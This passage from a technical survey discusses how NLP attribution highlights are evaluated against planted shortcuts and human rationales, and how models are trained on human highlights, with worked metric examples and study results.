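Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out a procedure for this. They took real texts, inserted made-up tokens that determined the label, and added the results to the training data. For instance, one token might always mean "positive". In harder versions, a token counted only if another was present, or the order of two tokens decided the label. Models trained on this data scored close to 100% on new texts whose labels followed the planted rule. Models trained without the planted data scored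 50%, so nothing else in those texts could have indicated the label.

Bastings and colleagues then checked whether attribution methods ranked the planted tokens at the top. The results depended heavily on details that a user would probably never hear about. A gradient is a list of numbers for each token, which has to be reduced to one score. With BERT, treating the list as a vector and using its length as the score found at least 99% of the planted tokens in seven of nine tests, and 87% at worst. Using the average of the numbers found between 34% and 46%. With an LSTM, an older type of network, the length-based score found about half of the planted tokens in six of the nine tests.

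Success with an easy rule didn't carry over to harder ones either. Another gradient method found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM, but only 35% of the planted tokens in long reviews when one token depended on another. Gradients can therefore work in some cases, despite Basu and Chakraborty's poor results with them.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested a less extreme, more realistic shortcut than made-up tokens that always determine the label. They altered film reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 on them. About 0.3% of the training reviews contained one of the names. Putting the "bad" actor into positive test reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "good" actor into negative ones cut it from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews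 contained a planted name, the model got every review with a misleading name wrong.

Swapping one name for another leaves an ordinary sentence, so this check avoids the problem with deletion. But the ground truth is less clear-cut, because at 0.3% the name affects many answers without deciding all of them, and the other words also affect the answers.

Eshuijs and colleagues also found a few attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that responded to the planted names and pushed the answer towards a label. They gave the model a review with a neutral name and copied in the internal values that the "bad" name had produced along the path through these heads. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. Switching off the heads greatly reduced the names' influence and had little effect on the rest of the classification. They used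 the finding to build an attribution method that traces the heads' contributions back to words, and they report that it detects shortcuts effectively.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, created cases where they knew what a model had based its answer on, without planting anything in the training data. They gave language models a passage that contradicted what the models had already learned. For example, a model would normally answer "Newport" when asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. If it answers "Ankara" after receiving a passage that places the headquarters there, it must have used the passage. When a second passage names Calgary, the answer also shows which passage the model used.

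They ran four highlighting methods on five models and four datasets. The best was MechLight, which they had adapted themselves. Like Eshuijs and colleagues' method, it uses particular attention heads. Ordinary attention performed poorly in most situations, as did integrated gradients, a popular method that averages gradients between a blank input and the real one. All four methods were less accurate on longer passages.

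When the input had two passages, their order distorted the highlights. Integrated gradients and word-by-word deletion tended to favour the later passage, while attention and MechLight tended to favour the earlier one. So even if the model answered "Ankara", a highlight on the Calgary passage might reflect that passage's position. The answer key is also more reliable for passages than for words. "Ankara" must have come from the passage that contains it, but the answer alone doesn't show how much the model relied on the words around it.

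## Comparing human highlights with model highlights

In intervention tests, researchers must run the model again for every highlight, and the results can depend on how they remove the words. Comparing model highlights with human ones takes less work, because people mark each text once and researchers can then score any number of models and methods against those marks.

ERASER, the 2020 benchmark that introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency, also made this comparison routine. It brought together seven English datasets in which people had marked the text supporting the correct answer. The datasets cover film reviews, the inference task, claims checked against Wikipedia, yes-or-no questions, reading comprehension, commonsense questions and reports of clinical trials. The marks range from single words in the inference data to full sentences in the reading-comprehension data. ERASER uses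 agreement with these marks to measure plausibility, and reports it separately from comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

### Scoring the overlap

Suppose an annotator marks "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive" in the film sentence, and the model's highlight is "gorgeous", "seductive" and "movie". Precision is the share of the model's words that the annotator also marked, which is 2/3. Recall is the share of the annotator's words that the model found, also 2/3. Token F1 combines them:

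F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.67

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared words by all the words that either of them marked. Here that is 2/4, or 0.50.

For a single text, F1 and IoU always rank highlights in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). ERASER instead uses IoU to compare whole phrases. A model's phrase counts as a match if its IoU with a human phrase is above 0.5, so it can still match if it leaves out a word like "the".

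Both scores can flatter a model that highlights too much. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotator and the model both mark "gorgeous" and "seductive" and both leave "a" unmarked, so they agree on three of the five words, an observed agreement of 0.60. Each marks three of the five words, so by chance they would both mark a word 36% of the time and both leave it unmarked 16% of the time, for an expected agreement of 0.52. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17.

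| Model highlight | F1 | IoU | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous, seductive | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| gorgeous, seductive, movie | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| the whole sentence | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Highlighting the whole sentence beats the three-word highlight on F1 and IoU, although it involves no selection at all.

These scores require a definite set of words, but an attribution method gives a ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve scores the ranking without a cut-off. Suppose a human highlights "gorgeous", "seductive" and "witty", and a method ranks the words "gorgeous", "movie", "seductive", "witty", "a". Precision is 1/1 at "gorgeous", 2/3 at "seductive" and 3/4 at "witty". The average of these three values, 0.81, is a standard estimate of the area. It would be 1 if all the human's words came first.

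### How stable the human reference is

In all of these scores, the human marks count as the right answer, but people don't always mark the same words. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) used marks from several sources, and the differences between them show that many factors affect what people highlight.

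About eight crowd workers chose a label for each of 263 English sentences from film reviews, then marked the words that supported their choice. Brandl and Eberle discarded the marks of workers who had chosen the wrong label and merged the rest using a threshold of half. For another 250 sentences, two native speakers with linguistic training were given the correct label and marked the words that supported it. Both sets of highlights support only the correct label, so they are of little use for comparison when a model gets the answer wrong.

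With longer texts, the human highlights may reflect only one person's judgement. In a set of 989 news articles about forced labour, two annotators highlighted evidence for indicators such as excessive overtime. Their highlights had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.73 on the 100 articles that both of them read, but only one of them read each of the other 889.

Brandl and Eberle collected new marks for roughly 100 claims about climate change, each with five statements from Wikipedia. They first tried crowd workers, who had trouble using the annotation website and understanding the task, and then turned to two students and one of themselves. These three annotators marked words as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.36. The claim "The polar bear population has been growing" specifies neither a place nor a period, and one of the statements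 retrieved for it mentions bears without saying which kind, so careful annotators can reasonably disagree about whether that statement is evidence.

The length of a human highlight also depends on the instructions, and a model that isn't given this length may mark a different number of words. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, prompted GPT-4 Turbo to list the important words in a text, with and without telling it how many words the annotators had marked. Providing the number raised its F1 from 29% to 43% on a dataset of factual claims, but made almost no difference on short inference examples. Some of the apparent disagreement about which words matter therefore comes from differences in how many words are listed.

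Researchers can also have people edit the text instead of marking it. An annotator might be asked to make the film sentence negative with as few changes as possible. If she writes "a dull, witless, off-putting movie", the three words she replaced become the human highlight. Her edits show which words she had to replace to change the label, so this method is closer to an intervention test than marking evidence is. But the highlight still depends on how she chooses to edit. She could have written "hardly a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which adds a word and replaces none.

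### Asking models for their own highlights

Brandl and Eberle compared people's highlights with the ones models gave when asked. They tested Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral, all instruction-following models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. For the reviews and the news articles, a model first classified the text. If it was right, they asked it for the words or passages that were evidence for its answer. For the climate claims, the model marked evidence in the five statements before giving an overall verdict, as the annotators had done. The second set of reviews was also translated into Danish and Italian, and native speakers highlighted the translations.

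| Task | Average length in tokens | Kappa with human highlights, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, English | 21 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 945 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Climate claims | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |

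Agreement was also moderate in most of the Danish and Italian tests. The exceptions were Mistral in both languages and Gemma in Danish, where agreement was 0.31 to 0.33.

Agreement was no better on the climate texts than on the news articles, even though the climate texts are much shorter, so length isn't the whole explanation. Obvious keywords seem to matter more. Articles about overtime contain "hours" and "day", and people and models both highlight those words. Evidence that an employer abused somebody's vulnerability is more scattered, and the most common words in those highlights were general ones such as "workers" and "labour". The climate scores also look less poor next to the annotators' agreement with each other, which was 0.36. That comparison is rough, because the models' scores cover only statements they classified correctly and use merged human highlights.

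Brandl and Eberle then used the English reviews and the forced-labour articles to test which words mattered to the models. They masked words step by step, each time choosing the highlighted words whose removal most reduced the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the alternative. The gap fell most steeply when they masked the words the models had highlighted, especially over the first 5–10% of tokens, and overall these words were at least as influential as the ones humans had highlighted. In the forced-labour articles, the gap often widened again after the early fall, perhaps because removing one piece of evidence changed what another implied.

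The models' own highlights also did better than those of two gradient-based attribution methods. The stronger of the two was layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and divides the credit for an answer among the tokens. It often gave most of the credit to tokens that carry no content, such as the marker at the start of the prompt. For one forced-labour indicator, 32% of the most influential words it found in Mistral's input were formatting, compared with about 2% for both the human and the model highlights. The model may need such markers to process the text, but a reader learns nothing from seeing them highlighted.

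This comparison with attribution is uneven. Brandl and Eberle used the model's responses to search for the most damaging order in which to mask the human words and the model's own words, whereas the attribution methods used their own order. When they masked the model's own words in random order, the early drop disappeared. Their result is better evidence that a model's list contains some very influential words than that the list as a whole beats attribution. The comparison between human and model words is fairer because both were ordered by the search, although a longer list gives the search more words to choose from.

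### A conflicting result

Fayyaz and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used the inference task, factual claims with evidence, and biographies of medical workers whose occupations the model had to identify. They asked models to name the important words, and also applied attention and two gradient methods to Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then masked the highlighted words all at once and counted how often the answer changed.

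The first attempt failed because, before any further training, the models were close to guessing on the first two tasks and often gave the same answer regardless of the text. Masking the entire text changed fewer than 2% of Mistral's and Llama 2's answers, so no highlight could pass a masking test, even if it listed everything the model had relied on.

So Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the models, training each one further on examples of the task with correct labels. The share of answers that then changed on the inference task was:

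| Words masked | Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words the model named | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| Words from the best attribution method | 50% | 47% | 46% |
| Words people marked | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Random words | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| All words | 69% | 57% | 81% |

For Mistral and Llama 3, removing random words changed the answer more often than removing the words the model had named. This may be partly because the models followed instructions poorly. They sometimes named the wrong number of words, or words that weren't in the text, so less of the text was removed. In all nine combinations of model and task, the best attribution method beat the named words, though by as little as three percentage points.

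The words people marked changed more answers than the best of the models' highlights in seven of the nine combinations, the same number in one, and fewer in one. Fayyaz and colleagues say that the models' highlights "consistently" fell short of the human ones, which slightly overstates the result. But human highlights were often a better guide to what influenced a model than any of the model's own highlights.

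The difference in training can't fully explain why the two studies disagree. Before fine-tuning, the models already identified occupations with 83% to 90% accuracy, so those results are the closest match to Brandl and Eberle's set-up. In those results, the words the models named changed 19% of answers for Mistral, 21% for Llama 2 and 37% for Llama 3, while the words people chose changed 44%, 50% and 41%. The best attribution method changed more answers than the models' named words for Mistral and Llama 2, but not for Llama 3.

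How the researchers masked the words probably matters more. Brandl and Eberle's strongest result comes from masking the first few words, chosen by a search, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues masked the full list. A model that names two decisive words and several irrelevant ones can do well in the first test and badly in the second. Brandl and Eberle also tested only correct answers and measured probabilities, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues included wrong answers and counted how often the answer changed. A probability can fall a long way before the answer changes. Neither study settles how faithful models' own highlights are in general, and both used small models by current standards.

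### Testing the link between overlap and faithfulness

The words people highlighted were influential in these experiments, but this doesn't show that a model highlight closer to the human one is more faithful. Human highlights can contain influential words on average even if, when texts are compared, the model highlights with more overlap are no more faithful than those with less.

Basu and Chakraborty tested this on the inference task. For each text, they calculated the IoU between the human highlight and the fifth of the tokens that an attribution method ranked highest. They compared this overlap with the highlight's win rate, the share of random word sets that it beat in their intervention test. If overlap were a good substitute for the test, texts with high overlap should also have had high win rates.

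The overlap between human and model highlights had almost no correlation with win rates. The six correlations, for attention and gradient highlights in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all between −0.018 and 0.033, and each was based on 351 to 493 texts. Samples of about 400 texts give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more, so a weaker one could easily have been missed. But even a correlation of 0.14 would be of little practical use, because overlap would account for only 2% of the variation in win rates.

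Measurement noise also makes these correlations look weaker than they are. The highlights contained only a few words, so one word more or less could change the overlap a great deal, and the win rate for a single text is a rough estimate. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's side experiments, GPT-2 was close to guessing on this task, and there is no particular reason to expect a model that guesses to rely on the words that justify the correct label. All six correlations also come from one dataset. They show that overlap was a poor stand-in for this intervention test on these models, but the result might differ for a model that does the task well.

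### Highlights in human rights cases

Measuring overlap also requires a human highlight for every text. An alternative is to show people the model's highlight and ask whether it justifies the answer, which is rationale-level feedback on a set of words. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) did this with decisions of the European Court of Human Rights in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*.

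They trained a version of BERT adapted to legal text to predict whether the court would find a violation. The model reached an F1 score of 0.77 on a dataset with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. They then extracted highlights with two methods. The first, MaRC, searches for a compact set of passages that preserves the model's prediction when kept and changes it when removed. The second, ISR, tries several attribution methods and passage lengths on each text and selects the combination whose highlighted passages change the prediction most when removed.

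Two legal experts examined ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five concerning the right to a fair trial and five the right to private and family life. Expert A read the facts of each case, without the court's reasoning, and marked the passages that supported a violation. Expert B then saw only the highlights from MaRC, ISR and Expert A, 30 sets in all. For each set, Expert B decided whether the passages together supported a finding of violation, and whether they were enough to infer one. Four legal experts had developed the guidelines over twelve pilot cases, because little guidance existed on how to judge such highlights.

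Namazov and colleagues rescaled comprehensiveness and sufficiency so that higher is better for both.

| | MaRC | ISR | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Cases where Expert B found the highlights neither supportive nor sufficient | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | not judged |

Many of the model-highlighted passages were unintelligible. ISR's highlights for one case include "the city . 6 . on an" and "to 1. m., the". Some passages stopped just before the legally important words. Expert A chose whole paragraphs or long parts of them, which preserved the order of events. Expert A's highlights were shorter than MaRC's (3,959 tokens against 5,183), and Expert B judged them far more sufficient.

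Namazov and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts despite strong faithfulness scores. Only MaRC scored well on both faithfulness measures, since ISR's sufficiency was barely above that of random words. But MaRC searches for highlights that do well on these same measures, so its scores are weak evidence of faithfulness. When the researchers removed the same share of words for every method and retrained the classifier, ISR did better than MaRC, and plain attention did best. Because the faithfulness results are unsettled, we can't tell from the experts' verdicts whether the model had bad reasons or the methods described its reasons badly.

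The verdicts show that a lawyer couldn't use most of these highlights. That is a failure of plausibility, partly due to how the highlights are presented. A passage that breaks off mid-sentence could still cover words that influenced the classifier.

Expert annotation of these ten cases cost thousands of euros, so Namazov and colleagues had three language models judge the same 30 sets of highlights. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, given no example judgements, agreed most closely with Expert B. Its kappa was 0.40 on whether the highlights were sufficient (95% interval 0.05 to 0.71) and 0.29 on whether they supported a violation. Gemma 2 scored −0.03 and −0.23 on the same questions, and Mixtral 0.22 and 0.03. Showing the models examples of Expert B's judgements helped Gemma but made Llama worse. Thirty judgements are too few to separate these models reliably, and newer models might do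 better.

### What overlap measures

Overlap measures how closely a highlight matches the words that particular annotators, following particular instructions, chose as grounds for a label. A high score is indirect evidence that similar readers would find the highlight sensible. Readers may accept a highlight that leaves out redundant words that the annotators chose, and they may reject one that contains the right words in unreadable fragments.

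A high overlap score doesn't show that a highlight is faithful. The shortcut classifier responds only to "movie", so the faithful highlight is that word, which would have an F1 of 0 against the human highlight. Highlighting the three adjectives that people chose would have an F1 of 1. Choosing an attribution method by overlap would therefore mean choosing the one that hides the shortcut.

Overlap between human and model highlights is more informative once the model highlights have passed an intervention test. A low score then suggests that the model relies on words that people don't regard as evidence. Fayyaz and colleagues' training results fit this reading. As Llama 2 learned the inference task, the F1 between one gradient method's highlights and the human marks rose from 35% to 47%. The increase must have come from the model, because the method and the marks stayed the same. F1 showed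 no such improvement for the words Llama 2 named when asked.

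## Training models on human highlights

Human highlights can also serve as training data. Most methods use them by adding a second term to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

loss = task loss + λ × highlight loss

The task loss is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and the highlight loss is large when the model's treatment of the words differs from people's highlights. The weight λ sets how much the highlight loss counts. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, call combining these losses the dominant approach to learning from highlights. Researchers also use it to discourage models from relying on shortcuts.

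### Removing the words people marked

An early method, by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), used film reviews. Annotators highlighted the words that supported each label, and the researchers made copies of the reviews with highlighted words removed. The classifier then had to be less sure of the copy than of the original. If s is its score for the correct label and m is a chosen margin, the requirement is:

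s(review) − s(review without the marked words) ≥ m

Removing the highlighted words from "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" leaves "a movie". The shortcut classifier, which responds only to "movie", fails because it gives both texts the same score. To pass, it has to respond to the adjectives. This training goal is comprehensiveness, with people choosing which words to remove.

However, the requirement doesn't stop the classifier from also using "movie". Both texts contain that word, so in a classifier that adds up word scores, subtracting one text's score from the other's cancels out the word's contribution.

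Hartmann and Sonntag report that the highlights produced better classifiers from the same number of reviews, but that annotators took twice as long as when they only chose a label. Without highlighting, they could have labelled twice as many reviews in the same time.

### Penalising words that should not count

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the opposite kind of mark. People identify the parts of the input that should not matter, and training makes the model less sensitive to them. For one text, the penalty is:

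λ₁ × Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

Here x_d is the number that represents word d, and p_k is the probability of label k. A_d is 1 if people marked the word as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how fast the summed log probabilities change as x_d changes.

For example, the three-word input "a gorgeous movie" might have "a" and "movie" marked as irrelevant. Each word has an x of 1, and a simple classifier adds up one weight per word and converts the total into a probability. If the classifier relies heavily on "movie", the weights might be 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5. They add up to 2, which gives "positive" a probability p of 0.88. With two labels, each gradient is (1 − 2p) times the weight, or −0.76 times the weight.

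| Word | Marked irrelevant (A) | Weight | Gradient | Added to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| gorgeous | 0 | 0.3 | −0.23 | 0 |
| movie | 1 | 1.5 | −1.14 | 1.31 |

The penalty is 1.33 × λ₁. A classifier with weights of 0, 2 and 0 also gives "positive" a probability of 0.88, but its penalty is zero. The task loss is 0.13 for both, so training on this text's label alone would not favor either classifier.

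Ross and colleagues recommend keeping the penalty and the task loss roughly equal in size, which here would mean setting λ₁ to about 0.1. Researchers usually choose such settings by accuracy on held-out data, but that doesn't work if the held-out data contain the same shortcut.

To test the method, Ross and colleagues put a grey square in a corner of images of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 55%, compared with 96% on images without squares. Penalising the network for relying on the squares returned its accuracy to normal. In another experiment, they combined measurements of flowers and tumours so that either set could predict the label. Removing the flower measurements cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but made almost no difference to a network trained with a penalty for relying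 on them.

These are good tests because the researchers altered the shortcut and checked whether the networks' answers changed. But the networks were tiny, and the researchers knew exactly where the shortcut was, whereas people who mark words in real texts usually don't know which shortcut a model will learn.

### Attention training on hate speech

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected human highlights for hate-speech detection, where shortcuts can do harm. A classifier may flag an innocent post merely because it mentions a group that other posts attack.

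The dataset contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three crowd workers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority label was kept. Mathew and colleagues set aside 919 posts for which all three workers chose different labels. Agreement was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. For each hateful or offensive post, two or three people then marked the words that justified the label. They marked about 5.5 tokens per post, while the average post in the dataset has 23.4.

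The researchers turned these marks into a target for the model's attention. Suppose three people annotate the film sentence, and all three mark "gorgeous", two mark "witty" and one marks "seductive". The words' averages are then 1, 0.67 and 0.33, with 0 for "a" and "movie". A softmax function converts the averages into weights that add up to 1. "Gorgeous" gets 34%, but each unmarked word still gets 12%. Multiplying the averages by 5 before applying the softmax raises "gorgeous" to 81% and lowers each unmarked word to under 1%. Mathew and colleagues tuned a setting that controls how concentrated the weights are. For normal posts, which have no highlights, the target is equal attention to every word.

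Training then penalises the distance between this target and the attention weights in the model's last layer. In a rerun by Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, a BERT model trained this way had these scores, with LIME supplying the model highlights:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.5% |
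| Plausibility (area under the precision-recall curve, out of 100) | 72.0 |
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 0.53 |
| Sufficiency (sign reversed, so high is good) | 0.12 |

The scores come from a single trained model, so they don't show how much the human highlights contributed. Mathew and colleagues found that models that classified well did not necessarily do well on plausibility or faithfulness, and that training on highlights reduced unintended bias against the targeted communities.

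The accuracy is hard to interpret because many labels are doubtful. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* describes a model that disagreed with 597 of the 1,922 labels in the test set. Two researchers reviewed these labels and judged 335 problematic, including some on posts labeled "normal" that contained derogatory language about a group. They reviewed only the disagreements, so the total number of problematic labels could be higher.

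### What a lower penalty means

After successful attention training, the model's attention resembles the human highlights. The model may now rely on the words people marked, or its attention may have changed while it still relies on the same words as before.

The second possibility can arise in a model with several layers. A lower layer can copy information about "movie" into the numbers that represent "gorgeous". The last layer then attends to "gorgeous", the word the annotators highlighted, and uses the copied information. The penalty is low even though the answer still depends on "movie". Gradient penalties have a similar weakness, because small changes to "movie" can leave the model's output almost unchanged even when removing the word would change it sharply.

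Researchers have repeatedly changed a model's attributions without changing what it relies on. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for this problem by training a sentiment classifier on one attribution method, then checking it with others. They compared a version that learned from labels only with two that had an added constraint. One had a penalty on its last-layer attention, and the other had to bring its attention rollout, which combines attention across all layers, close to the human highlights. The first five rows below show how well each method's scores matched those highlights, out of 100.

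| Measure | Labels only | Last-layer attention penalised | Rollout forced to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |
| F1 on similar test reviews | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| F1 on long film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 |

ALTI and DecompX trace each word's contribution through the model's layers. The penalty on last-layer attention more than doubled the score for that attention but barely changed most of the others. In a layer-by-layer check, only the top layer improved. Forcing the rollout to match raised every score, which suggests that the model came to rely more on the marked words, but it also made the model a worse classifier.

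The attention penalty improved average results on reviews from other sources. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on the marked words doesn't seem to be the cause, since the other attributions had hardly changed. Much of the gain came from fewer training runs turning out badly. The study covers only sentiment and one pre-trained model, though it averages 15 runs of each version.

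Checking attributions that were not used in training can help detect problems, but those attributions can be wrong too. Researchers can test the penalty more directly by training two classifiers on the same data, one with the penalty and one without. They then replace words that people marked as irrelevant, for example "movie" with "film", and compare how much each classifier's answers change. If the penalty has reduced reliance on "movie", the classifier trained with it should change its answers less. The test is clearest with a planted shortcut, like Ross and colleagues' grey squares, but most studies of human highlights have no such check.

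### Training for faithfulness as well

Another response is to make faithfulness part of the training goal. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, combine three losses:

loss = task loss + α_f × faithfulness loss + α_p × plausibility loss

The system has a task model, which gives the answer, and an extractor, which scores the words. The plausibility loss trains the extractor to reproduce human highlights. The faithfulness loss trains the task model so that the extractor's highlights score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The two parts can be separate language models or share most of their parameters. Sharing parameters gives the extractor more information about how the task model works but less capacity to imitate human highlights.

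This training changes the task model to fit the explanation. That is fine if it works, because a highlight becomes faithful once the model depends on it. But good scores on the two measures are then weaker evidence of faithfulness, as they are when a search picks highlights for their scores. The model might learn the required responses to texts with words removed while still treating complete texts much as before.

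On five English datasets, the best version of UNIREX beat the strongest baselines by an average of 32.9% on a combined score for accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness. People in a user study also found its highlights more plausible than those from other methods. However, a method can raise the combined score by improving plausibility alone.

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, pursue the same three goals but connect the two parts more closely. Picking the top-scoring words is an all-or-nothing step, which normally prevents the task model's errors from guiding the extractor. REFER uses an estimate of the missing gradient to get past this step. On the inference task, the plausibility and faithfulness losses had these effects:

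| Measure | Without the two losses | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Token F1 with human highlights | 0.254 | 0.792 |
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 0.243 | 0.329 |
| Sufficiency (low is good) | 0.205 | 0.059 |
| Accuracy on a broader inference dataset | 74.7% | 74.1% |

The highlights improved greatly by these measures, but the model didn't become more accurate on either familiar or unfamiliar texts.

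Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also varied the share of training examples with human highlights from 0.1% to 100%. Plausibility changed little up to 10%, but at 50% it was about as high as at 100%, so a developer could save half the cost of annotation with little loss of plausibility. Faithfulness showed no clear relation to the share of examples with highlights, and task performance fell as that share increased.

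The highlights also stayed fairly convincing when the model was wrong, so a user could see similarly sensible words highlighted beside right and wrong answers. Their token F1 with the human highlights was 0.80 on correct answers and 0.70 on wrong ones. Sufficiency worsened from 0.049 to 0.157, which suggests that the highlighted words accounted for less of the model's confidence when it was wrong.

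### The cost in accuracy

Resck and colleagues tried to measure how much accuracy a developer must give up for more plausible highlights. Their method doesn't use an attribution method during training. Instead, the classifier receives a human highlight and some random sets of words from the same text, and it has to give the human highlight the highest score for the correct label. The added loss is:

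−log(e^(score of the human highlight) / sum of e^(score) over all the sets)

If the human highlight scores 2 and two random sets score 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41. If all three score the same, it is 1.10.

The researchers trained several series of models, varying the weights on the task loss and the added loss, then chose a good compromise from each series. The table shows how accuracy and plausibility changed, in percentage points, compared with a model trained only on the task. Plausibility is again the area under the precision-recall curve, calculated from LIME's scores.

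| Dataset | DistilBERT: accuracy, plausibility | BERT-Mini: accuracy, plausibility | Word-count model: accuracy, plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, without "offensive" posts | −0.80, +1.11 | −0.84, +2.46 | −9.35, +6.96 |
| Film reviews | −0.28, +0.50 | +0.28, +0.39 | +0.56, +0.85 |
| Sentiment of tweets | +0.09, +1.32 | +0.37, +0.64 | +0.24, +0.40 |

The trade-off is clear on HateXplain, especially for the word-count model. Accuracy and plausibility both rose in five of the nine cases, although some of these changes are too small to mean much. The researchers picked the compromises by hand from results on the test data, so the reported results are probably better than a developer could expect on new texts.

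Sufficiency improved for most of the models, while comprehensiveness usually fell slightly. The gain in sufficiency is unsurprising, since the added loss also trains the classifier on highlights by themselves.

Resck and colleagues use this design to answer Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that training for plausibility is training to persuade. They say their method changes how the model decides and never adjusts the explainer to convince anyone. This is a reasonable defence against the problem with attention training, because the classifier can't lower this loss just by rearranging its attributions. It could still learn to respond well to human highlights on their own while it keeps using other words in complete texts. The small gains in plausibility for most of the language models suggest that LIME's scores for complete texts often changed little.

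### Which highlights help a model learn

Some human highlights may teach a model more than others. An obvious way to choose them is by sufficiency, because if the highlighted text alone is enough to get the right answer, it should contain the information the model needs.

*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) found some support for this idea. It used MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset in which a model judges whether a proposed answer to a question is true. BERT was right 68% of the time with the full passage and 74% with only the sentences people had marked.

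Highlights helped on average, but they made some answers worse. For 26% of the highlights, the model answered wrongly from the marked sentences, and in 27% of those cases it would have been right with the full passage. Overall, highlights changed about 7% of all answers from right to wrong and about 13% from wrong to right. Removing highlighted words did much more damage than adding the same number of irrelevant ones, and the advantage disappeared once about 40% of the highlighted words were gone.

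Carton and colleagues adjusted the training penalty for missing a human-marked word relative to the penalty for adding an unmarked one, and made the model highlight whole sentences. They also let the model see the unmarked words, and ignored human highlights that had led it to a wrong answer. These changes improved accuracy by between 0.4% (on the inference task) and 3% (on MultiRC).

The inference task shows how sufficiency can mislead. After training on human highlights, BERT answered almost perfectly from them, probably because the highlights revealed the label. Annotators' instructions differed by label. For "neutral" pairs, they could highlight words only in the second sentence, so the position of the highlights was a clue to the label.

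Kamp and colleagues tested the link between sufficiency and learning more broadly, using four language models and 14 task versions built from six datasets, including HateXplain, film sentiment and argument recognition. Training the last layer's attention on highlights improved the average result in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version. The clearest success was BERT's recognition of arguments on new topics, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

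Sufficiency did not reliably predict which highlights were useful. Across the six datasets, better sufficiency went with larger gains for BERT, but the correlation was far from statistically significant (p = 0.33), and the other models showed little or no relation. For individual texts, the researchers often found the opposite of what they had expected, with models classifying texts correctly more often when the highlight was less sufficient, meaning the surrounding words contributed more.

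Part of this reversal comes from the measure itself, which Kamp and colleagues calculate for the correct label. A value of 0.8 is possible only if the model gives that label a probability of at least 0.8 on the full text, so a very insufficient highlight tends to belong to a text the model classifies correctly. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that models learn more from insufficient highlights, and the failure to find the expected relation is more informative.

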